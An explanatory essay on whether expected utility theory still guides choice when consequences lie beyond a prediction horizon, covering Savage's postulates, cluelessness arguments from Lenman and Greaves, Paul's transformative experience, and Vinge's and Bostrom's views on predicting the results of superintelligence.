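# Expected utility when consequences cannot be predicted

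## What expected-utility maximisation asks of an agent

Expected utility theory is an account of rational choice for agents who are not certain what their acts will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up its basic rule in the slogan that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Economists have long used the theory to predict what people do. Philosophers and statisticians also use it as a norm, to say what people should do, and consequences that nobody can predict are a problem for this second use.

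Many acts have effects that last for centuries, or that depend on the decisions of other people or of minds more intelligent than the agent's. Beyond some point, the prediction horizon, the agent has no justified model of what the act leads to. Critics of expected utility theory doubt that "choose the act with the highest expected utility" still means anything when most of what matters lies beyond that horizon. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what the rule assumes.

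### The formula

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be, described as fully as the decision requires. Each act, combined with each state, yields an outcome: everything that follows from the act and bears on its value. The agent's probabilities measure her confidence in each state, and her utilities measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an act A is then

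EU(A) = P(s₁) × u(A in s₁) + P(s₂) × u(A in s₂) + …

with one term for every state.

Take someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent. The utilities below are invented.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

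She should take it. Leaving it would be better only if she put the chance of rain below two in nine, or about 22 percent.

Utility is a separate quantity from money. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage retells an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A pauper acquires a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket brings 10,000 ducats on average, yet nobody would call him a fool for selling it for 9,000. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth grows with its logarithm. If the pauper owns 100 ducats (an invented figure), this rule implies that he should accept any offer above about 1,300 ducats.

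The outcome entered for rain and no umbrella includes both a wet coat and whatever the wet coat leads to. *Why you must maximize expected utility* (Benja, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a complete description of the world, past, present and future, and defines the outcome as all the information in it that matters to the agent's final values. One commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate with an outcome that includes everything the agent's act could ever affect, and that using a smaller one requires somebody to decide what to leave out.

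### Where the numbers come from

Few people consciously assign probabilities to events. Defenders of the theory answer that what people would choose reveals their probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the example of a bet that pays $100 if a certain politician wins re-election. Someone who would pay at most $25 for the bet has a probability of 0.25 for that event, even if they have never put a number on it. Two theorems generalise this idea.

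John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved theirs in 1947. They considered lotteries, meaning options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, then one can attach a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Those numbers are her utilities. The choice of unit and zero is free, much as it is for temperature, so a utility of zero has no special meaning and only ratios of differences between utilities do. In plain words, the axioms are these:

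- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when the same chance of some third thing dilutes both.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B, then no third outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it would spoil A for her, and none is so wonderful that the tiniest chance of it would make B the better choice.

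Benja illustrates independence with a coin toss on which a correct bet on heads pays $10,000 and a correct bet on tails pays $100. Anyone who would bet on heads should still do so if they learn there is a 3 percent chance that the organiser will cancel the game. Continuity sounds more alarming, since it implies that a person who prefers $50 to $40 would accept some tiny risk of death for the extra $10. The usual reply is that people do this whenever they drive an extra mile to save money. Benja thinks an agent could reject continuity and still be coherent. Someone who refused any chance of an infinite evil would have consistent aims, although that one concern would override nearly everything else.

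Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which suits a casino better than most of life. Savage did without them. His agent ranks acts, where an act is simply a list assigning an outcome to each state, and he proved that if the ranking obeys seven postulates, the agent behaves as if she had both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and preferred acts with higher expected utility. The ranking pins the probabilities down uniquely. His postulates come to this:

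1. The agent can rank all acts, with ties allowed and no circles.
2. Where two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers.
3. Learning that an event has happened does not change which outcomes she prefers.
4. Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
5. She prefers at least one outcome to some other.
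6. She can divide the world into events so small that changing an act's outcome on any one of them, to anything at all, does not overturn a strict preference.
7. If an act is no better than each of the outcomes another act might bring, it is no better than that other act. The same holds with "no worse" in place of "no better".

The second postulate is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. For example, if a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrats would win, he should buy it now. The sixth postulate rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. Savage thought this no great loss, because nobody who crosses a street to greet a friend treats death as infinitely bad. In a note to the second edition, he added that he and Peter Fishburn had found, to his surprise, that the seven postulates together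 imply an upper and a lower limit on utility.

Both theorems assume that an agent has a complete and orderly ranking of her options, and derive numbers from it. They do not supply a ranking to an agent who lacks one. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, which would fit the feeling of indecision better than calling it indifference. He guessed that this approach would be unfruitful, but granted that only a serious attempt could settle it. There is a separate dispute about whether the axioms bind an agent who cannot predict the consequences of her acts.

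### A standard and a procedure

"Maximise expected utility" can mean a standard that determines which choice is right, or a procedure for an agent to carry out: list the states, assign probabilities and utilities, multiply, add and compare. Chess shows how far the two can differ. In any position, the rules determine which moves lead to the best result the player can force. No player can find those moves by going through every line of play, so players search a few moves ahead and rely on experience.

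Most careful defenders of the theory treat it as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the central question as what criteria an agent's preferences should satisfy. Benja compares the perfect expected-utility maximiser to a Carnot engine, the theoretical ideal of a heat engine. A perfect agent could work out in advance what to do in every conceivable situation and record it in one giant table. Nobody can build such a table or a Carnot engine, but engineers learn from the Carnot ideal how to build real engines.

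Savage wanted the postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. Suppose a person gives all 32 possible results of five coin tosses the same probability, but also thinks four or five heads more likely than heads on each of the first two tosses. He has contradicted himself, because the chances are 6 in 32 and 8 in 32. Savage acknowledged that the theory doesn't determine which opinion to drop. He also assumed that thinking takes no time or effort, while admitting that this is far from the truth. A more realistic theory would count calculation as an act that requires both, but then the agent must decide how long to deliberate about deliberating, and Savage suspected that the regress had no useful end.

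The distinction between expected utility as a standard and as a decision procedure matters because an agent can fall short of the rule in two ways. She may have probabilities and utilities that settle which act is best but be unable to do the calculation. The standard still applies, because there is a best act whether or not she can identify it. Alternatively, she may have no probabilities for the states that matter. Expected utility depends on the agent's own probabilities, so both the standard and the procedure require them. Replying that the theory was never meant as a procedure therefore answers the objection that agents can't do the calculation, but not the objection that they may lack the probabilities.

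### Small worlds and the grand world

Early in his book, Savage considered how much the "world" in a decision should include. His examples of what a person might be uncertain about range from whether a particular egg is rotten to the entire history of the universe, and any of them can serve as the world. In principle, choosing a larger world does no harm, because each state of a smaller world is a set of states of the larger one. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" fully describes a state of a world of one egg, but in a world of twelve eggs it covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. Savage was tempted to use the history of the universe as the world for every decision, but held back because the idea is vague, perhaps incurably so.

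Savage described the choice as a conflict between two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent who followed the first to its logical end would consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail and against every unknown state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability. He added that people can't plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. So they apply the first proverb only within a small world, a simplified problem with a short list of states and outcomes. He could give no general rule for choosing the small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

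Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Ken Binmore calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are bridges one cannot cross before reaching them. He reads Savage as holding that the theory is valid only in small worlds. This reading goes somewhat further than Savage's passage about the proverbs, which complains about the procedure. Elsewhere in his book, Savage says he has used the single grand decision about how to live as an idealisation to guide his whole argument.

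However, he found a problem with small worlds that is more fundamental than labour. Suppose Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The small world treats each option as having a certain outcome, but the value of that outcome depends on events the small world leaves out. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and either car will seem a mistake if illness in the family causes a financial emergency. An outcome in the small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain outcomes of its own.

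When the value of a prize depends on the event being bet on, the probabilities inferred from an agent's bets can also be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely, and that the convertible is worth 20 to him in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one. A ticket that wins him the car if the summer is dry is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. A ticket that gives him a two-thirds chance of winning it in an unrelated lottery is also worth 10, because the car is worth 15 to him on average and ⅔ × 15 = 10. He is therefore indifferent between the tickets, and anyone inferring his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he puts the chance of a dry summer at two thirds. That figure is wrong, even though his bets are consistent, because it ignores the car's higher value to him in a dry summer.

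Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield probabilities that differ from those of the grand world in this way. He could find no test for the fault that works without knowledge of the grand world. He thought the danger was remote, and for lottery drums it surely is. His confidence is harder to share for acts whose results change in value with events far in the future.

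### Four kinds of ignorance

"Unpredictable" covers several conditions, and they do not all make the same trouble for the formula.

Someone betting on a throw of three fair dice does not know how they will land, but she knows that there are 216 equally likely results. Economists call this risk, and the bettor has every value she needs to calculate the expected utility of her bet.

When the odds are unknown, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, an agent can list the possible states but has no basis for fixing their probabilities. Savage discusses an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. One could treat two white, two black and one of each as equally likely, which makes the chance of a mixed pair one third. One could instead give each ball an even chance of being white or black, which makes it one half. Both calculations start from the same lack of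 information. In Savage's view, the agent can still decide, because her willingness to bet reveals her own probability. Critics who find this answer too quick think that probability describes only the bettor, not the urn.

An agent is unaware of a possibility if they have never thought of it. In Savage's best-known example, a man offers to finish an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. If he is also unsure whether one bad egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage says he can split the two states (good or rotten) into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. He can handle any other doubt the same way, but this doesn't help if it has never occurred to him that a guest might be allergic to eggs, because his list of states leaves that possibility out. *The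 Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) defines a large world as one like this, in which the agent does not know or anticipate everything relevant. Formal theories of unawareness try to account for possibilities the agent has not thought of.

The remaining kind is ignorance of what follows from things one already knows. The ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is an example. It doesn't depend on chance or hidden information, and anyone with enough patience could calculate it, but most people asked to bet on it would treat the ten possible digits as equally likely. Chess is similar, because players can see the whole position but can't work out all its consequences. Savage's theory excludes this kind of doubt because it assumes an agent who sees every logical consequence of her beliefs, and such an agent would know the digit. A person who considers all ten digits equally likely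 is being sensible, but she doesn't meet the theory's standard of rationality.

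## The argument that unpredictable consequences cannot be maximised over

Critics who think that expected utility theory breaks down past the prediction horizon rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Expected utility ranks two acts only if the agent can value their outcomes, or can show that whatever she cannot value would not change the ranking.
2. In some choices, most of the value at stake lies past the prediction horizon and depends on which act she chooses.
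3. She has no justified probabilities or utilities for what lies there.

It follows that in those choices, expected utility does not rank the acts.

Premise 1 allows for things the agent cannot value because she seldom needs to value everything. To compare two acts, she needs only the difference between their expected utilities, and anything that contributes equally to both cancels. Someone choosing between the bus and the train can ignore how good the rest of history will be if it will be equally good either way. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls a condition of this kind "non-reversal", meaning that taking the unforeseeable effects into account would not overturn the verdict reached from the foreseeable ones.

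An example with invented numbers shows how the condition can fail. An agent must choose between acts A and B. She is 90 percent sure that the consequences will stay within what she can model, in which case A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. Otherwise the consequences extend beyond her prediction horizon, and A is worth x and B is worth y.

| | Within the horizon (0.9) | Past the horizon (0.1) | Expected utility |
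|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | x | 9 + 0.1x |
| Act B | 6 | y | 5.4 + 0.1y |

The expected utility of A exceeds that of B by 3.6 + 0.1(x − y). If x and y are equal, A is better by 3.6, however large or small they are. But B is better if y exceeds x by more than 36. If the far consequences could be worth thousands, 36 is a small gap, and the agent needs some reason to think that y does not exceed x by that much.

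Making the unpredictable case less likely raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If the chance of running past the horizon is 1 percent instead of 10, B has the higher expected utility once y exceeds x by more than 396. At 0.1 percent, y must exceed x by more than 3,996. How reassuring this is depends on how much could be at stake, which the agent doesn't know.

x and y are averages. If the agent had a probability and a utility for everything that might happen past the horizon, she could calculate both and finish the sum. She could write down numbers anyway, but the critics object that she would have no more reason for those numbers than for others that would reverse her choice.

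### What the agent may be missing

An agent might lack probabilities, utilities or a list of outcomes, and each gap gives a different version of premise 3.

The first difficulty is assigning probabilities. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, imagines someone who must pull a magic lever to the left or the right and knows only that the fate of the world depends on its position. She can list the outcomes and knows which is better, but she has no idea which position leads to which. Critics object that calling the chances equal treats a lack of evidence as if it were evidence of a fair coin.

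In the running example, suppose that civilisation past the horizon is either flourishing, worth 1,000, or ruined, worth 0. Then B is better than A if the probability of flourishing is more than 3.6 percentage points higher under B. Few people could defend such a precise estimate of how one act affects the fate of civilisation. In Anthony DiGiovanni's version of the argument, the agent's evidence supports a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

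An agent may also know what will happen but not what it would be worth to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people are in this position when they decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. She uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When Mary first sees red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience "epistemically transformative" and thinks that having a child is another one.

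Before she leaves the room, Mary does not know how red will look to her. She therefore does not know what feelings and desires seeing it will cause, or how intense they will be, and cannot justify assigning the experience even an approximate value. Paul thinks that a prospective parent is in the same position, and that for many people parenthood also replaces some of the preferences they would have used to judge it. Paul concludes that neither having a child nor remaining childless is a rational choice if it is based on what parenthood would be like. A person might guess the value correctly, but only by luck.

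Decision theorists have rules for agents who lack probabilities, but Paul explains why those rules don't help an agent who can't value the outcomes. The maximin rule, for example, is to pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to choose the steak, because she has eaten good and bad meals before and can value each result. But a first-time visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite can't assign a value to the taste of Vegemite, so she can't apply the rule. Splitting the outcome into "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't solve this, since she still doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be.

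Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a person can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. They imagine that Mary reads about a fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. If she reads that half of those who eat durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can divide her confidence equally between the two outcomes. Besides testimony, she can use other people's behaviour and similarities to experiences she has had. People who have never been tortured also know that they should refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars.

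This reply seems right about Vegemite, and largely right about parenthood, because many people have tried each and can report what it is like. It helps less with consequences that nobody has experienced. Suppose an act will lead, centuries from now, to a society whose members have minds and pleasures very unlike ours. We can't observe anyone living in that society or ask them about it. Our only evidence is how closely their lives would resemble lives we know, and that evidence gets weaker the stranger the society is.

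Finally, the agent may lack an adequate list of outcomes, like the man making an omelette who has never thought of a guest's allergy. A landowner who opened a coal mine in 1700 could not have listed global warming as a possible result, because nobody worked out that carbon dioxide warms the planet until the nineteenth century. This gap is harder to notice than the others, because the landowner could have filled in every cell of his table and thought it complete, while the person at the lever knows what she is missing.

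Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is part of the foundations of expected utility theory, assumes a fixed set of possible world states and a fixed language for describing them. In an early online discussion about building superintelligent AI, one commenter argued that an agent will find both out of date as it becomes more intelligent. An agent who has to plan around a mind smarter than her own faces a related difficulty, since that mind may do things she would never have listed as possible.

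### Lenman's bandit

The best-known early statement of the worry is James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which criticises consequentialism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Its central story, quoted in Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, is set in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. A bandit called Richard destroys a village and kills everyone but a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim of compassion. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the harm Hitler did to millions of people is among the consequences of Richard's mercy.

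Shiller explains that the story needs no extraordinary coincidence, because sparing almost anyone alive in Angie's time would have had the same result. Hitler's family tree, traced back to Angie's generation, has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ places. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Most people of the time who had any descendants in the twentieth century could therefore count Hitler among them.

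Shiller reconstructs Lenman's reasoning in two steps. First, acts that affect who is born change the membership of later generations more and more over time, and generations made up of different people have very different histories. Second, a great many acts affect who is born. Greaves gives the example of pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays both the helper and the old lady by a few seconds, and they in turn delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of the pause.

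Lenman inferred that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his resulting argument against consequentialism. If consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because that act also changed who would be born and has consequences that nobody can trace. But he obviously acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

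Most consequentialists would answer that an agent should maximise expected value, and that saving Angie had a high expected value whatever it led to. Lenman anticipated this answer and raised several objections to it, which Chappell reports and disputes.

One objection is that the agent can disregard the invisible consequences only by assuming that they are as likely to be good as bad. This assumption seems to apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. In the case of Savage's urn, for example, it gives different probabilities for a mixed pair depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves replies that a restricted principle is enough for cases like Richard's.

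Lenman also objected that, even if the invisible consequences did balance in expectation, saving a life would be an extremely weak reason for action compared with the much larger stakes. Chappell and the MIT notes both point out that this is a mistake. A life is worth no less because other lives are also at stake. In the running example, if the agent is entitled to treat the expected difference between x and y as zero, then A is better by exactly 3.6, whether x and y are in the tens or in the billions.

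A more troubling objection is that knowing an act makes no difference to the far future is unlike having no idea whether its effects there will be wonderful or catastrophic, so it is unclear why both should count as zero. Chappell answers that we should feel differently about the two cases, and wish for more information in the second, but that this need not affect how we choose. That is a good answer if the agent has reason to think the good and bad possibilities equally likely, but it assumes what is in dispute if the agent has no justified probabilities. Chappell thinks the burden of proof lies with the sceptic, because consequences we know nothing about give us no reason to prefer either act, so the reasons we can see should decide. A critic will say that having no estimate of 0.1(x − y) is different from estimating it to be zero.

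Lenman's argument therefore does not by itself threaten expected utility theory. He showed, at most, that we cannot tell which act will have the better actual consequences. Greaves agrees, and thinks we are never justified in being much more than 50 percent confident that one act will turn out better than another. But expected utility theory was made for agents who don't know how things will turn out. An argument against it also needs premise 3, which is a claim about what the agent is justified in believing now.

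Lenman could also avoid the problem by giving up consequentialism. According to Chappell, he granted that the invisible consequences matter, but thought that they matter as an earthquake does and have no bearing on whether someone acted well. Even if that is a good view of morality, it doesn't help an expected utility maximiser whose utilities depend on how the far future goes, because she already counts those consequences among the things she is trying to bring about.

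### Risk and infinite sums

Two other difficulties are easy to confuse with this one, but neither is a problem for the theory. The first is extreme risk. Suppose that past the horizon, under either act, a fair coin decides between an outcome worth a million and one worth minus a million. Then x and y are both zero and A is better by 3.6, although the agent cannot predict which outcome she will get. The second is that the act with the higher expected utility may be unlikely to turn out best. Chappell compares a 10 percent chance of saving a million lives with the certainty of saving one. The gamble is the better choice even though it will probably turn out worse.

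In other cases, the agent knows every probability and every utility, and the sum has no definite total. The standard example is the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the stake is 2ⁿ/n units of utility, which the player wins if n is odd and loses if n is even. Since the probability of that result is 1/2ⁿ, the expected utility of the game is

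1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the sum approaches about 0.69. Taking one gain and then two losses at a time (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) gives half of that, and a suitable order can give any number. Decision theory provides no reason to prefer one order to another, so the game has no expected utility.

A player of the Pasadena game has all the information she needs, but her expected utility depends on the order in which the terms are added. If utility has an upper and a lower limit, as Savage's postulates imply, the sum is the same in any order and the Pasadena game cannot arise. These limits help much less with the choice between A and B, where the agent lacks information. Even if every outcome must be worth between 0 and 100, y might still exceed x by more than 36.

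Real acts may resemble the Pasadena game. Someone who considers stranger and stranger consequences of a donation to charity may find that the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so that her running total never settles. But this problem arises only if she has probabilities for the strange consequences, and according to premise 3 she has none.

### Everyday choices

The premises seem to hold for far more choices than the critics have in mind. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers someone who could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub. Suppose the foreseeable results of helping are worth 4 more than those of going to the pub. If each choice leads to a different population within a few generations, the full difference is 4 + (x − y), where x and y are now the values of everything unforeseeable that follows from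 helping and from going to the pub. Going to the pub then has better consequences if y exceeds x by more than 4, and there is no longer a 90 percent chance that the consequences stay within the horizon.

The same goes for the version of the argument about utilities. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary has escaped from her room and someone asks her on a date. If she thinks there is any chance that the date will one day lead to parenthood, she needs a utility for parenthood to decide whether to go. Almost any decision could lead to an experience new to the agent, so they say that Paul's argument, if sound, threatens nearly every application of decision theory.

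Many philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. Hájek calls it absurd, and perhaps pernicious, to deny that donating to Oxfam is better than going on a killing spree. He was discussing a separate problem, whether there is any fact about what an unperformed act would have led to, but his remark applies equally here. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends treating unforeseeable consequences as if they cancelled out, on the ground that practical rationality is impossible otherwise. It concedes that the principle of indifference has no independent justification.

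Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should bother a consequentialist no more than scepticism about the external world bothers someone who believes in that world. The comparison is imperfect because we have no evidence that a demon is deceiving us, but we do have ordinary biological evidence that a short delay in conception changes which child is born.

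An absurd conclusion shows that some premise is false, but not which one. Lenman took it as obvious that Hitler acted wrongly and concluded that consequentialism must be rejected. His opponents agree that Hitler obviously acted wrongly, but they reject a different premise. So a critic of expected utility theory could accept that the theory doesn't rank helping the old lady against going to the pub. She would then have to explain what makes helping better, and why her explanation doesn't depend on the unforeseeable consequences she says nobody can value.

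Alternatively, she could restrict the argument to choices that differ from the everyday ones in some relevant way. We have no reason to think that helping an old lady across the road is more likely to lead to saints than to tyrants in the year 3000. Other acts push the future in a particular direction. For example, Chappell mentions preventing child deaths from malaria, which may leave the world with a permanently larger population. There are reasons to think this would be good, reasons to think it would be bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. It is harder to claim in this case that the unknown effects favour neither act.

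A restricted argument needs a stronger second premise. In the running example, the critic would have to show that the choice between A and B affects the far consequences systematically, that this effect could be worth more than 36, and that nothing the agent knows settles which act the effect favours. This makes the argument more believable but narrower. Unpredictable consequences alone would no longer defeat expected utility theory, and the critic would have to examine each choice separately.

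### Which premise each defence denies

Some defenders deny premise 2, that most of the value at stake lies past the horizon and depends on the act. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act become negligible over time. Shiller has argued for a similar view, claiming that chance events erase the influence of earlier choices.

Premise 3, that the agent has no justified probabilities or utilities for consequences she cannot predict, has more opponents. Greaves thinks that in everyday cases the agent should consider an unforeseeable effect equally likely to follow from either act, so that its contributions to their expected utilities cancel. Others point out that one can be confident of the result a smarter mind will bring about without being able to predict how. An agent who worries about possibilities she has not thought of could add a catch-all entry to her list of outcomes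 and assign it a probability and a utility. Some defenders of expected utility reject the demand for justification. They say that an agent has to choose something, and that her choices reveal probabilities and utilities whether or not she can give reasons for them.

Philosophers who represent beliefs by sets of probability distributions usually accept premise 3, if it means that no single distribution is justified. They modify premise 1 instead. On their view, an agent can rank A above B without assigning each a single expected utility, as long as A has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

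The remaining response is to accept the whole argument but deny that it leaves the agent without guidance. Even if expected utility does not rank the acts, she can set aside the consequences she cannot compare and choose by the rest.

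## Predicting the results of a smarter mind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, encountered the prediction horizon when he tried to write a story about a mind more intelligent than his own. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that no one could write such a story. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down whenever we consider intelligences greater than ours. If he was right, and such minds will one day decide what happens, an agent today cannot evaluate any act whose important consequences come after those minds arrive.

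### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network, through closer links between people and machines, or through biology. He called the event the Singularity because our models of the world would fail at that point and we would have to discard them. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

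If the new minds only thought faster than we do, we could guess at their behaviour by asking what people would do with more time. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity mattered more. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours much as ours differs from a dog's. It might copy and merge parts of itself, and Vinge suspected that the notions of good and evil would fit it badly because they assume separate, lasting minds. In that case we would have trouble judging the value of the results as well as predicting them.

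He also thought that people could still influence the event, since even the largest avalanche has a small trigger. But he added that the right nudge may not be clear. The critic of expected utility theory can draw two of her premises from these remarks, that the choice matters enormously and that the agent has no justified view about which option is better.

Vinge's essay relies mostly on analogy. Arbital gives an argument based on Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves. In general, nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be equally smart. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the unpredictability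 of superintelligent AI as an impossibility result on the same grounds.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest. A person might still predict most of a champion's moves, since a player who matches the champion on nine moves out of ten can lose on the tenth. Arbital notes that the argument may also fail in very simple, closed domains, where we may already know the best way to play. No mind can play noughts and crosses better than an adult who has mastered it. Most importantly, the argument is only about moves, while Vinge's wall also requires the results to be unpredictable.

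### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper used similar reasoning to argue that nobody can predict the course of history. History depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because predicting it in full would mean making it now. The physicist David Deutsch has taken up this argument, and Vaden Masrani, a critic of longtermism, uses it against expected values. The argument applies even without superhuman minds, because ordinary research also leads to discoveries that nobody can predict.

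To calculate the expected utility of an act whose effects last for centuries, an agent needs probabilities for outcomes that nobody yet knows enough to foresee. A landowner who opened a coal mine in 1700 would have needed nineteenth-century physics to see that he was contributing to global warming. To foresee the effects of our own acts, we may likewise need physics that won't be discovered until the twenty-third century.

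One can often predict what a discovery will achieve without predicting its content. A patient may be fairly confident that researchers will develop a better drug for her disease within twenty years, without knowing which molecule it will be. That confidence is what she needs to choose between an irreversible operation now and a treatment that keeps her stable. Commenting on Vinge's claim, the physicist Michael Nielsen made the related point that calling an event predictable means we do not give every possibility the same probability, and rarely means we are certain of it.

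Nielsen added that we can identify things that no future technology will do. Special relativity implies that if we could send signals faster than light, we could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody will ever send such signals. In 1982, two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and this limit would also apply to a superintelligence.

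The second example also lends Popper some support. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, yet for more than fifty years they did not see what followed from them. A forecaster in 1950 could have listed a quantum copying machine among possible future inventions and given it a respectable probability, even though the evidence needed to rule it out was already available.

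Popper's argument therefore casts doubt on detailed forecasts but not on broad ones. This is a bigger problem for an expected utility maximiser if the value of her options depends on the details. For the patient it probably doesn't. For someone trying to improve the next thousand years, it may matter a great deal whether the next major discovery makes energy or weapons cheaper. The argument gives her a reason to distrust her probabilities for such things. To show that she has no such probabilities, a critic would also have to show that past discoveries, physical limits and everything else she knows provide no guidance at all.

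### The 1998 exchange

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping it would be examined more closely than such sweeping ideas usually are. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week open email discussion followed. The claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable drew the most criticism.

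The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity. He pointed out that this is a very strong claim, because it denies that anyone could know anything about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since we could not anticipate how anything we do now would affect the world afterward.

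This consequence is unwelcome, but that does not make the claim false. We may not be able to steer the event. Bostrom needed a positive reason to think we can predict something useful, and he offered one, which he called the track hypothesis.

Bostrom argued that people can influence the values of the first superintelligence because they will create it, or perhaps become it. He expected a superintelligence to keep its fundamental values and to have the technology to make the world conform to them. The future of the world will then depend on those values. The plausible candidates are the values that many of the most influential people will hold at the time, and he thought there might be fairly few of these. Each candidate defines an attractor, the state of the world that realises that value as fully as possible. Once events are heading towards an attractor, they continue until they reach it.

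If the hypothesis is true, an agent can calculate expected utilities without predicting any of the events that lead to the final outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she assigns a utility of 100 to the world that results if the superintelligence has the values its creators intended, and 0 to the world that results if it has values nobody intended. An act that raises the probability of the intended values from 0.6 to 0.7 then adds 10 to expected utility, and she should take it if its drawbacks subtract less than 10.

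Bostrom himself saw several difficulties. A serious mistake could give the superintelligence an unintended value. He thought a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because it is hard to see why anyone would build it. Even if we knew the superintelligence's value, we might not know what world it would produce. Being told that it will maximise pleasure doesn't tell us which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or what it would be like to live there. So an agent might have a probability for a track but no utility for it.

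The assumption that there are only a few tracks is also doubtful. Two people who both want a superintelligence to promote happiness may mean slightly different things by the word, and a mind that pursues one meaning as far as physics allows may produce a world that the other person would hate. There could therefore be far more tracks than we have names for values. The hypothesis also requires the world to stay on its track, though lasting institutions might give some reason to expect that it would.

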